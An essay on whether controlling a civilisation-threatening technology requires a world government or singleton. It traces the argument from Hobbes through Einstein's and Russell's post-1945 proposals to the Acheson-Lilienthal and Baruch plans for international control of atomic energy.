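# Does stopping a dangerous technology require a world government or a singleton?

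## The claim, and the kinds of world order it compares

World government is the idea of all humankind living under one common political authority. Kings, popes and philosophers have wanted it since antiquity, often for the sake of peace or because they thought politics should copy a unity they saw in God or reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. Since 1945, others have argued more narrowly that once people can make something that could destroy civilisation, independent states cannot be relied on to control it, so a single authority must stand above them. Nuclear weapons were the first real case, and later writers have extended the argument to engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence and weapons that do not yet exist. Critics answer that a world authority is unachievable, that it would become a tyranny, or that the world can manage without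 one.

In the study of international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states. The term does not mean disorder. Theorists of the "English school", such as Hedley Bull, hold that states under anarchy still follow many shared rules. The opposite of anarchy is hierarchy, in which one actor can command the others and make them obey. A state is a hierarchy within its own borders, where it has sovereignty, meaning supreme legal authority, backed by force, over a population and a territory.

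Enforcement means making a party keep a rule that it would rather break. A court can fine a company because the court has police and the company has no army to resist them. Rules between states are hard to enforce against great powers, which are states that others cannot coerce without unacceptable losses. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions against a small country, but each of its five permanent members can veto any measure against itself.

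### The argument in premises

In its general form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some technology can devastate civilisation.
2. Some states will have reason to build or use it.
3. Sovereign states cannot reliably bind themselves to leave it alone.
4. Only an authority above states can bind them.
5. So the survival of civilisation requires such an authority.

Different thinkers emphasize different premises. Albert Einstein, who called in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, began from premise 1, arguing that technology had shrunk the planet and left every nation open to destruction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies mainly on premise 2 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which describes technologies that states have strong incentives to use even though all of them would be better off if none did. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist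 of the Cold War, relied on premise 3, since he thought neither superpower would disarm unless it was sure the other had too. Alexander Wendt and the historian Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), rely on premise 4, since they hold that a global body without a monopoly on weapons could not stop a great power that went rogue. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), disagrees with the others about premise 4, because he thinks states can restrain one another through common institutions with no ruler over them.

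Premise 2 joins two claims, and one can be true without the other. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the "neorealist" school, agreed that states have good reason to build nuclear weapons, but denied that they have reason to use them against each other, because doing so would certainly ruin them too. His argument applies only when the danger comes from deliberate use, so it doesn't cover a pathogen that might escape from the laboratory that made it.

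The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone, because a state can have a reason to do something and never do it. Craig fills this gap with a standard definition of anarchy as a condition in which major war is possible, and infers that if nuclear arsenals remain in that condition for long enough, a nuclear war will eventually happen. Whether it will depends on how the risk changes over time. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total never rises above about 18 per cent. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that anarchy keeps the yearly risk from falling towards zero. The record so far cannot test this assumption, because even with a steady 1 per cent risk, the probability of no nuclear war in the eighty-one years since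 Hiroshima would have been about 44 per cent.

The parts of the argument are older than the atomic bomb. Dante wrote in the fourteenth century that when two equal rulers quarrel, a third party with wider jurisdiction must judge between them, which is an early version of premise 4. The reasoning behind premise 3 comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in a state of war, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and that they can escape it only by setting up a sovereign. He thought kings were in the same condition and compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. Yet he did not call for a sovereign over the kings, because they still protect their subjects' industry and so their standoff does not cause the misery that lawless individuals suffer. Immanuel Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*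 (1795), proposed a federation of free states rather than a single ruling power, which he feared would become a despotism. H. G. Wells added technology to the argument in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel that foresees atomic bombs and has the nations disband in favour of a world government. By his own account, its thesis is that the growth of scientific knowledge has made separate sovereign states impossible.

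The nuclear argument applies Hobbes's reasoning to states, which he had exempted. A government that cannot prevent the destruction of its cities in an afternoon no longer protects its people's industry. Hobbes's premise that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest also becomes roughly true of countries once a poor one can own a few warheads. The philosopher Gregory Kavka named this extension the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). It still has defenders, including Henrik Skaug Sætra in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022).

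### A scale of world orders

Several different arrangements might count as "an authority above states", and others fall a little short of it. The table lists them roughly by how much a state gives up. Dominance by one power is in the last row because it is a separate route to the same end, in which other states give things up because they have to.

| Order | What a state gives up | Who acts if a great power breaks the rules |
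|---|---|---|
| Treaties among equals | Only what it has promised, and it can usually withdraw | The other parties, each on its own account |
| Concert | The practice of settling major questions alone | The other great powers together, if they can agree |
| Limited-purpose authority | The final say over one technology | A global body with binding powers in that field |
| Union of mutual restraint | Freedom from constitutional limits that apply to every member | The other members and their common institutions, none of them supreme |
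| World state | Sovereignty, and any forces fit for war | The world state, which holds the legitimate monopoly of organised force |
| Dominance by one power | Whatever the dominant power demands | The dominant power, and nobody if it is the offender |

A concert is a standing arrangement in which the great powers settle major questions jointly while each stays sovereign. Deudney proposes the union of mutual restraint and calls this kind of order "negarchy" to distinguish it from both anarchy and hierarchy. World government, in the strict sense, is any public authority with the power to make and enforce law over all states. The term therefore covers both the limited-purpose authority and the world state, and a body that governed only fissile material would qualify.

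The literature uses "world government" more loosely than this, and some disagreements are about the term. Craig's earlier essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) applies it even to the gradual strengthening of existing international agencies. Richard Falk, who opposes world government, defines it much more strictly, as requiring at least compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some central leadership. Deudney rejects a world state but calls his own scheme a federal world government. Falk and Deudney could therefore disagree about "world government" while wanting rather similar things.

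The scale also fails to separate how much an authority governs from how strong it has to be. A body in charge of nuclear weapons alone would have a very narrow remit, but if it had to overpower a state that had hidden some, it would need more force than any state on Earth. Morgenthau drew the inference in 1957, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament amounts to setting up a world government. If he was right, the arrangements in the middle rows of the table are unstable, since anything strong enough to work would grow into a world state and anything weaker would revert to treaties. Much of the disagreement between Craig and Deudney is over whether these arrangements could last.

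Dominance is the route that advocates of world government tend to like least, but the argument does not exclude it. Bostrom accepts that, for the danger from technology, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on the rest in an emergency. Craig considers an American version, in which the United States gains the means to defeat every rival's nuclear deterrent and makes the rivals choose between joining its order and military defeat. He thinks success would remove the danger of general nuclear war, but that the attempt might well start one. James Burnham, an American writer of the early Cold War, thought a world state could come about only through conquest. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word "singleton" for any world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, however it arose.

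### Necessary, sufficient, worth the danger

People who argue about world government often slide between three claims: that a single authority is necessary for survival, that it is sufficient, and that it is worth its dangers. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *p* be the probability that civilisation suffers devastation under the best available order without a single authority, and *q* the probability with one. To call the authority necessary is to say that *p* is close to 1. To call it sufficient is to say that *q* is close to 0. Whether it is worth having depends on more than either. Write *D* for the loss from devastation, *t* for the added chance of a global tyranny, *T* for the loss from that tyranny, and *C* for the cost of getting from here to there. Then the authority is worth having if

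(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *t* × *T* + *C*.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.05. The authority is then not necessary, since the world would probably survive without it. If *D* is 100, *T* is 80 and *C* is 5, it is still worth having when the added chance of tyranny is 20 per cent (an expected benefit of 25 against an expected loss of 21), but not when that chance is 30 per cent (25 against 29). These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the example shows that a person can favour a world government without thinking it necessary, or think it necessary but too harmful.

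Bostrom argues that much stronger global governance would be necessary in a range of scenarios. He does not think it would be sufficient, because some technologies might let a small group of private people do the damage, and to stop them a state would also need to watch its own population closely. He says the two together would be enough for most of the dangers he describes, but he declines to judge whether they would be worth having. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* describes a similarly qualified position among advocates, who argue that only a world government can solve the gravest global problems but do not claim that it would solve them easily.

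An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* sorts the standard objections into three: world government is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Only the third contradicts the argument's conclusion that world government is necessary. Fear of tyranny bears on whether a world government would be worth having. Infeasibility, the most common objection, doesn't show that it is unnecessary, and if it is both necessary and infeasible, the outlook is bad. By 1960 Morgenthau more or less held both views. He was convinced that only a world state could end the nuclear danger, and he couldn't see how the Cold War powers would ever agree to one. Craig, in an interview with E-International Relations, grants that world government looks like a total impossibility but says that people should accept the logical answer regardless, or else admit that they are content with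 eventual extermination.

A world order is logically necessary for stopping a dangerous technology if no other order could stop it, and practically necessary if no other order is likely to. One coherent description of a world that stays safe without a single authority is enough to refute the logical claim, however improbable that world may be. It doesn't refute the practical claim, which has to be tested against the historical record and can be more or less well supported.

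Craig seems to rely on the logical reading while offering evidence for the practical one. He wants a solution that removes the danger of nuclear war reliably and permanently, and if anarchy is by definition a condition in which major war is possible, only ending anarchy will do. But a world state may also fail that standard. Waltz warned that resistance to one could bring endless civil wars, and a civil war inside a world state could be fought over its arsenal. If no order can eliminate the risk, orders have to be compared by how much risk each leaves, which is a practical question. Bostrom states his claim in practical terms. He calls it plausible that states without effective global governance would fail to restrain themselves, and points out that they have often failed at easier problems.

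Something that is necessary in practice can also stop being necessary. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be good enough. The weapon and the means of detection determine how close an inspector can come to certainty and how much a cheat could gain from the remaining 1 per cent. Means of detection can change, as they did with photographic satellites, which did not exist in 1946.

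## World government after Hiroshima: Einstein and Russell

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing his first article about the atomic bomb on 9 August 1945 when he learned that a second one had fallen on Nagasaki. A Glasgow weekly published the article on 18 August. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), an American article of the same date, was subtitled "One World or None". In October, Albert Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the novelist Thomas Mann and others in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to PeaceVoice's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

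Russell and Einstein both wanted a single authority to hold all the major weapons, and both thought the world had only a few years to create it. They disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union would not join.

### Einstein's proposal

Einstein made his case in the *Atlantic Monthly* of November 1945, in an article that the *New Zealand Herald* reprinted as *Control of Atomic Bomb*. He argued that war was inevitable as long as powerful nations were sovereign, though he did not predict when it would come. This had been true before the bomb, so he thought the bomb had made war more destructive without creating a new problem. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but that civilisation would survive because enough thinking people and enough books would be left to start again. By 1947 he thought that little civilisation would survive.

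Einstein offered almost no argument for the claim that war was inevitable, although the rest of his case depends on it. He seems to have taken it as the plain lesson of history. In a private letter he complained that his fellow physicists opposed secret armament but would not accept the conclusion that only a world government should have military power. He wrote that there was "an either–or" on this question, and he had no patience with people who hoped for a clever compromise.

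Einstein argued that the United States should give the secret of the bomb neither to the United Nations nor to the Soviet Union. He compared doing so to a man who hands half his capital to a prospective business partner, who might then start a rival firm. Einstein wanted the secret to go instead to a world government founded by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which would commit all their military strength to it. He thought it helped that only three powers mattered. He proposed that the Soviet Union write the first draft of the constitution, because it lacked the bomb and distrusted those who had it. One American, one Briton and one Russian would then negotiate the text, since six or seven people would probably fail. Smaller countries could join later, propose changes, or safely stay out.

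This government would have power over all military matters. It could also intervene in a country where a minority oppressed the majority and so created instability that leads to war. Einstein gave Argentina and Spain as examples. He granted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but he did not think conditions there threatened peace, and he saw no need for any of the three founders to change its internal structure. This exemption is hard to defend on principle, but it was probably unavoidable, because Stalin would not have signed a constitution that allowed others to remove him.

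Einstein said he feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more. He also had a better argument. He expected that if states did not set up a world government by agreement, one would come anyway, when a war or series of wars left one power supreme over the rest. If he was right, refusing to build a world government doesn't avoid the risk of tyranny, because it leads to a worse government built by conquest. But the argument depends on his forecast. If sovereign states can go a long time without a war that one of them wins outright, then refusing does avoid the risk.

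He rejected gradual steps for a similar reason. If the United States moved slowly and kept the bomb secret, he thought, other countries would see its secrecy but not its good intentions, and their suspicion would make war more likely. He also expected the secret to get out. He thought Americans overrated money, when another country needed only the people, the materials and the decision to go ahead. He was right that the secret wouldn't last, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

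By 1947, the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and Moscow had rejected it. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) blamed both sides. The Americans had declined to promise not to use the bomb first, which fed other countries' fears. The Soviet leaders rejected any supranational authority on principle because they believed their social system could not survive under one. Einstein now proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join a world government and, if it refused, forming one without it.

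Einstein admitted that he saw "great peril in such a course" and proposed safeguards against it. The partial government would impose no penalty on countries that stayed outside and would always be ready to admit them. It would keep no military secrets, and Soviet observers could attend every session. Members would keep only local police. Their pooled forces would serve away from home in mixed units, as the regiments of Austria-Hungary had, so that no region would have its own army. Voters in each country would elect delegates by secret ballot to represent the people rather than their governments.

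These safeguards address Soviet suspicion better than they address the original problem. If war between powerful sovereigns is inevitable, a union of every country except the Soviet Union still leaves two of them, one now much larger. Einstein replied that such a mixed body would be less likely to start a war than any single state. That may be true, but then the danger depends on a power's makeup as well as its sovereignty, and his 1945 argument did not allow for that.

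He also wanted to forbid members to secede, and he listed civil war among the resulting risks. He wanted the authority to have its own atomic bombs, solely to deter an atomic attack by an aggressor or by "rebellious nations". He thought rebels might have the bomb too, so he did not assume that a world government would have a monopoly on it.

### Russell and the American monopoly

Russell (1945) gave a shorter version of the argument in his Glasgow article, *The Atomic Bomb*. "Either war or civilization must end," he wrote, and ending war required an international authority with the sole power to make the new weapons. The authority would take over all uranium and guard the ore with its own troops. States would then hand over their existing bombs and the plants that made them. After that, the authority would be irresistible, and Russell expected nothing worse than an occasional revolt that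 it could easily put down.

In the next paragraph Russell called all this Utopian. He thought neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its arms, because each would insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. As a second-best, the Americans could use their temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere else, or at least in every country that would not enter a close alliance with them and share its military secrets. If this took one or two wars, they would be short, and a new league under American leadership could then secure the peace. Russell thought the American government was too scrupulous to do it. Failing that, he hoped one power would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep order over whatever was left.

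The second-best option, coercion, would be easy only while one side had the bomb, and each year of waiting would make it harder. This explains the urgency of what Russell said over the next three years. Many commentators have since accused him of calling for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Ray Perkins examined the record in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994) and found the charge too crude. Urging war outright is different from urging the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepts international controls. Urging that threat is also harsher if one believes Moscow will probably refuse than if one believes it will probably give in.

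Perkins finds that Russell never urged war outright. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly urged the threat of war and said he expected the threat to work. A typical example is his speech to the Royal Empire Society in London in December 1947, which the writer Harold Nicolson (1947) heard and described in *Marginal Comment*. Russell told the audience that world government could come about by consent, by compulsion or through a federation of right-minded nations. He chose the federation because he expected the great powers to veto government by consent, and compulsion to mean a third world war. But once the federation was strong enough, it would tell the other nations to join or face force. Nicolson saw that this brought back compulsion, and he noticed that it shocked some of the liberals in the room. He also asked who would decide which nations were right-minded, since no tribunal existed that all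 sides would accept.

In 1948 Russell became less sure that the threat would work. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Moscow still refused the American plan. In March he repeated the call for an ultimatum but offered no opinion on whether the Soviet Union would yield. In a private letter in May, he told Walter Marseille, a psychoanalyst with his own scheme for enforcing world peace, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. According to Perkins, Russell took the harshest of these positions only in this letter.

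Douglas Lackey, another philosopher who has studied Russell's writings on nuclear weapons, doubts that the distinction between threatening war and calling for it matters much. He argues that an ultimatum telling a state to give up its sovereignty is so likely to fail that the two come to nearly the same thing. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialism. But if Einstein read the Soviet leaders correctly, they thought outside control would bring down the system that kept them in power. That would make refusal more likely than Russell supposed, which supports Lackey's argument. Russell himself acknowledged in a 1959 interview that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have the bluff called.

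Some arithmetic shows what the policy depended on. Let *c* be the chance that Moscow gives in, *W* the loss from a short war now, *r* the chance of a full atomic war later if nobody issues the threat, and *D*, as before, the loss from devastation. If the ultimatum removes the later danger whether Moscow submits or loses, it is worth issuing when

(1 − *c*) × *W* < *r* × *D*.

With invented figures of *c* = 0.5, *W* = 20 and *D* = 100, the left side is 10. If a later war is nearly certain (*r* = 0.9), the right side is 90 and the case for the threat looks overwhelming. If *r* is 0.05, the right side is 5 and the threat does more harm than good. Russell's case therefore relied more on his belief that war would otherwise come than on Soviet compliance, which his critics and defenders have mostly argued about. He probably also underestimated *W*. Perkins accepts Lackey's point that in 1945 Russell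 was wrong about how easily the United States could win.

### The quarrel of 1947 and the manifesto of 1955

Einstein opposed the threat while it was still being considered as a policy. In November 1947 he wrote to Russell about a magazine article in which Russell called for a US-led grand alliance to press the Soviet Union into accepting control of atomic energy. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a group of physicists campaigning on the dangers of the bomb, and offered to reprint the article if Russell would change it. In *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (2000), the philosopher David Blitz compares the letter with Einstein's marked copy of the article, which Blitz found in Russell's papers.

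Einstein thought the Soviet refusal made sense from Moscow's side. The plan required the Soviet Union to meet its obligations at once but let the United States decide when to hand over its bombs. Large numbers of Western inspectors might also upset the Soviet Union's internal balance. Russell had inferred that Moscow was stalling until it could win an atomic war, and Einstein warned that printing this would add to the talk of preventive war already common in America. If the world had to organise without the Soviet Union, Einstein wanted a government with a central military force rather than an American-led alliance. He also asked whether Russell could write of self-interest instead of "pressure".

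Russell refused because he thought the only hope of peace, and a slender one, lay in frightening Russia. He had favoured appeasement before 1939 and did not want to repeat that mistake. He denied having said that Moscow was planning aggression. He wrote that it expected to have to fight a defensive war, and that "the line of action is the same in either case".

That reply is the weakest part of his case. A government that arms because it hopes to conquer may give way when conquest becomes riskier, but one that arms because it expects an attack then has another reason to arm. Einstein's approach assumed the second kind of government. He too corresponded with Marseille, and History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR* quotes letters from 1948 in which he wanted Russia to see that aggression would gain it nothing and that joining would bring advantages. But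 he had no evidence that Stalin would find those advantages large enough. Nobody tried either policy, so we can't tell from events which man judged Moscow correctly.

Einstein and Russell came together again because the weapons had changed, and so had Russell's view of who was dangerous. The Soviet Union ended its blockade of Berlin in 1949 without a war, Stalin died in 1953, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in 1954. Russell came to put more of the blame on the United States. Now that both sides had nuclear weapons, an ultimatum could no longer lead to a short war. In February 1955 Russell asked Einstein to join him in a public statement. Einstein agreed, but his letter reached Russell just after Russell had heard that Einstein was dead.

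Russell presented the statement in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included the French chemist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a member of the Communist Party. The statement acknowledges that abolishing war would require unwelcome limits on national sovereignty. Its closing resolution, which Blitz quotes, urges governments to admit publicly that a world war cannot serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully, but it does not ask for a world government. Einstein and Russell were now asking sovereign states to restrain themselves, which both had thought useless in 1945.

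In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), Russell still held that humanity could be safe in the long run only under a world authority with a monopoly on the major weapons. But he no longer wanted anyone to impose it. As first steps, he proposed that the two blocs reduce tension and negotiate disarmament, with neutral countries helping them find terms.

### The Soviet scientists' reply

In late 1947 four leading Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov, A. N. Frumkin, A. F. Ioffe and N. N. Semyonov, answered Einstein in an open letter, "Dr. Einstein's Mistaken Notions". They argued that "world government" was an attractive label for the supremacy of American capital, which wanted open borders so that it could expand. They said sovereignty protected peoples who had only just escaped colonial rule, and had protected the Soviet Union against foreign intervention after 1917. Einstein was willing to begin without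 Moscow, and they took this as proof that the scheme would serve one side, whatever he intended. This was also the official Soviet position. Andrei Zhdanov, a senior Soviet leader, called world government "a slogan specially aimed at the Soviet Union" in a speech that year, which World Socialism's *Notes by the Way* quotes.

Einstein replied in 1948. He shared the scientists' preference for a socialist economy and understood why a country with their history feared outsiders, but he did not accept that capitalism caused all wars. He also found it inconsistent that they passionately opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it just as passionately among states. He told them he supported world government because he saw no other way to remove the danger of total destruction.

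The point about anarchy is a good one, but it does not answer their practical objection. In 1947 the Soviet Union could count on about six of the fifty-seven votes in the UN General Assembly. Einstein had promised that in a world of law Russian security would be equal to American security. To a country that expected to lose every important vote, that meant equality under laws that its rivals wrote. The veto protected the Soviet Union against this, and world government would have taken it away. This explains why a state can refuse a single world authority without being irrational or bent on war, though it does not show that the world could be safe without one.

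### How much a world government should govern

The federalists, as supporters of a world federation called themselves, also disagreed about its powers. Minimalists wanted it to handle only security. Einstein leaned this way by 1947, though he suspected that experience might force the federation to take on some economic matters too. In a letter quoted in Global Governance Forum's *Albert Einstein*, he proposed a permanent world court to keep the executive within its mandate, and a guarantee that each country could choose its own economic, political and cultural institutions.

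Maximalists thought that peace without justice would not last, because people would rebel against an authority that merely policed an unfair world. In 1948, a committee led by Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, published a draft world constitution along these lines. It proposed a government with a president, a council chosen through nine regions, and powers to tax and regulate trade. It also declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race.

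The most detailed plan was *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), in which the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn rewrote the UN Charter article by article. They started from the minimal aim but moved a long way towards the maximal one. States would disarm completely, in stages, under inspection, and a world police force would replace their armies. Nations would keep every power that the revised Charter did not hand over. But the police force needed money, so Clark and Sohn added a system of world revenue. They also added a development authority, because they thought extreme inequality would endanger the peace. Their plan suggests that a body with a narrow purpose may still need broad powers.

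Minimalists could answer that a smaller transfer of power would frighten fewer governments. But the reduction is smaller than it looks, because even a world government concerned only with security must be able to defeat any member that rearms. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr objected to both camps, arguing that a constitution cannot create the sense of community that makes people obey it.

James Burnham, who cared little for constitutions, accepted in 1947 that someone had to monopolise atomic weapons but thought that states would never agree on who. He argued that only the United States and the Soviet Union were in a position to try, so the Americans should build what he openly called an empire, with enough power to exercise decisive control over world affairs. Unlike federalists of both kinds, he did not want an authority that could overrule Washington as well as Moscow. Russell's ultimatum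 falls between these positions. He wanted a democratic world government in the end, but he would have reached it through American supremacy, and he did not explain how the Americans could later be made to give that supremacy up.

### The war that did not come

All these plans assumed that time was short. Einstein named no date for the next war, so no number of quiet years can strictly refute him. But his advice depended on war coming soon, because he rejected gradual measures on the ground that there was no time for them. Russell went further and gave a rough timeframe. In ten propositions of 1947, which Blitz reproduces, he held that only a single government with a monopoly of the more formidable weapons could prevent great wars. He thought that war was inevitable sooner or later if diplomatic pressure on Moscow failed, and that humanity would settle the issue "during the next few years".

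The pressure for world government failed, and in the seventy-seven years since the first Soviet test there has been no atomic war. How far this counts against Einstein and Russell depends on how soon they expected one. If there were an even chance of atomic war in every ten years, the odds of getting through seventy-seven years without one would be about 1 in 208, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. It is hardly evidence at all against a risk nearer the 1 per cent a year considered earlier, so it barely tests the prediction that war would come eventually.

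Einstein expected powerful sovereign states to go to war, and he thought that once atomic bombs were plentiful and cheap, atomic warfare would be hard to avoid in any new war. The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 helps to show that the second step was wrong. American and Chinese troops fought each other for almost three years, and the United States had atomic bombs throughout but did not use them. When General Douglas MacArthur pressed for a wider war against China, President Truman dismissed him. Einstein underrated the ability of governments to fight a war while holding back their worst weapons.

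Russell made a different mistake by overlooking an option. In November 1948 he told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet policy did not change, the choice lay between war before Moscow had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, and submission. Perkins points out that he left out peaceful coexistence, though Russell had described something close to it in October 1945. He suggested then that the United States might keep the bomb and protect any country that joined it in an alliance and agreed not to build its own. He offered this as a less effective substitute for world government and claimed only that it would make world wars less probable. The North Atlantic alliance of 1949 was roughly that arrangement, although Britain and later France built bombs of their own.

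## A global authority for one technology: the 1946 plans for atomic energy

Einstein and Russell wanted a world authority to hold all the major weapons. In March 1946 a small group of American officials and scientists proposed a much narrower kind of body, a limited-purpose authority. It would own the world's uranium and the plants that turn it into bomb material, and states would stay sovereign in everything else.

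The idea of a global authority for one technology rests on the hope that a dangerous technology may depend on some material or process that is scarce and hard to hide. An authority that controlled only that material or process would not have to govern armies, borders or constitutions, so states might accept it even if they would refuse a world state. The 1946 plans for atomic energy are still among the most detailed attempts to design such a body, and several proposals for an international AI agency borrow from them.

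### Why inspectors would not be enough

The American government had promised to seek international control of atomic energy but had no plan. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to draft one. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. They finished in about seven weeks, and historians usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

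In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious scheme they had started from, a treaty outlawing the bomb with inspectors to check compliance. Their main reason was that peaceful and military work share most of their steps. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs. If nations may run such reactors for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to find out what the owner intends to do with the plutonium, which is much harder than finding the reactor.

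A single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would take a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, because they would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

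Inspection would also leave nations as rivals. A government that had signed in good faith might still fear that its neighbour was cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues at Yale (1946) added in *The Absolute Weapon* that the temptation to cheat grows as an agreement succeeds, because a single cheat gains more power over the other states when more of them keep their promise.

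The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reached a similar view in January, before either of the American plans existed. In *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* (1946), they wrote that no inspection system could be perfect in a world of sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". Craig describes the remark as being about a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating, but it concerned inspection in general. They still recommended looking for a workable system, because the alternative was an arms race. They called a world state the final solution, though "as yet apparently unattainable".

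Whether 99 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after inspectors catch someone. Let *d* be the chance that they catch a cheat, *s* the chance that other states then punish it, *G* the gain from getting away with it, and *L* the loss from punishment. Cheating pays if

(1 − *ds*) × *G* > *ds* × *L*.

If *d* is 0.99 and punishment is certain, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain is more than 99 times the loss. If punishment follows only one time in ten, a gain of about a ninth of the loss is enough. So nearly perfect inspection deters very little when nobody is likely to act on it. The chiefs wrote that sanctions were as vital as inspection, and that the Security Council veto probably ruled sanctions out.

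This treats the 99 per cent as a deterrent. A government deciding whether to give up its own bombs also wants protection against the remaining 1 per cent. For that purpose, the chiefs were right, even if the inspectors are a good deterrent.

### One owner for mines and plants

The consultants proposed changing what was illegal. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and it alone would carry out the dangerous work. Any uranium mine opened by someone else would then be a violation in itself, so nobody would need to judge the owner's intentions.

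This depended on favorable physics and geology. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants believed that rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions, so surveyors could narrow the search.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped with getting the raw material, making enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning either into a weapon. The Authority would therefore have a monopoly on mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium production, and research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually generate power with "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat so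 that it did not readily explode. A government that diverted the fuel from one such power station would need perhaps two or three years to make a few bombs. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and thought only an authority that did its own research could keep redrawing it.

They soon needed that flexibility. Denaturing plutonium turned out not to work well, since plutonium from ordinary power reactors can also make a bomb. A modern version of the plan would have to class more of the industry as dangerous, so the Authority would have to own more of it.

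The consultants thought a secret programme would be almost impossible to hide because it would have to go through many steps between the mine and the bomb. If, for illustration, there were six steps and inspectors had an even chance of spotting each one, a cheat would get through all six only once in 64 attempts. But this calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and a state that is good at hiding one step is probably good at hiding the others. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was less confident. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record his view that it would not be difficult to hide any of the American enrichment processes inside a large industrial plant.

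The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. They did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

The Authority would have no army either. Its plants would have to be on some country's territory, and the consultants accepted that it could never stop a great power from seizing them. They thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be little more than a token. Instead, they proposed spreading the mines, plants and stockpiles among countries so that no nation had a large advantage. If one nation seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know what it intended, and the others could take over the plants on theirs.

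So the plan gave a world body ownership of the technology but left military force with the nations. Putting a plutonium plant in every major country would make the balance fairer, but it would also greatly shorten the time each country would need to build a bomb, a drawback the consultants said little about. In 1946 only one country had such plants. The Joint Chiefs estimated that another great power would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives with outside help in getting equipment, and fifteen to twenty without it.

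### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept most of the consultants' design, including the Authority's monopoly of dangerous work and the distribution of plants. He was vaguer than they were about mines, which the Authority would bring under its "dominion" in ways that depended on the deposit. His one large addition was punishment for violations.

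In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch asked for penalties fixed in advance and as immediate and certain as possible. They would apply to any state that possessed a bomb illegally, separated bomb material, seized one of the Authority's plants, interfered with the Authority's work, or ran a dangerous project without its licence. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto penalties against itself, an exception Baruch wanted for atomic energy only.

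He had a practical reason. He thought that once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a nation that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared secretly, which left little time for debate. The military advice he received also supported his position. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told him that only fear of punishment could make people want to comply, and that a majority of the Security Council should be able to order punishment.

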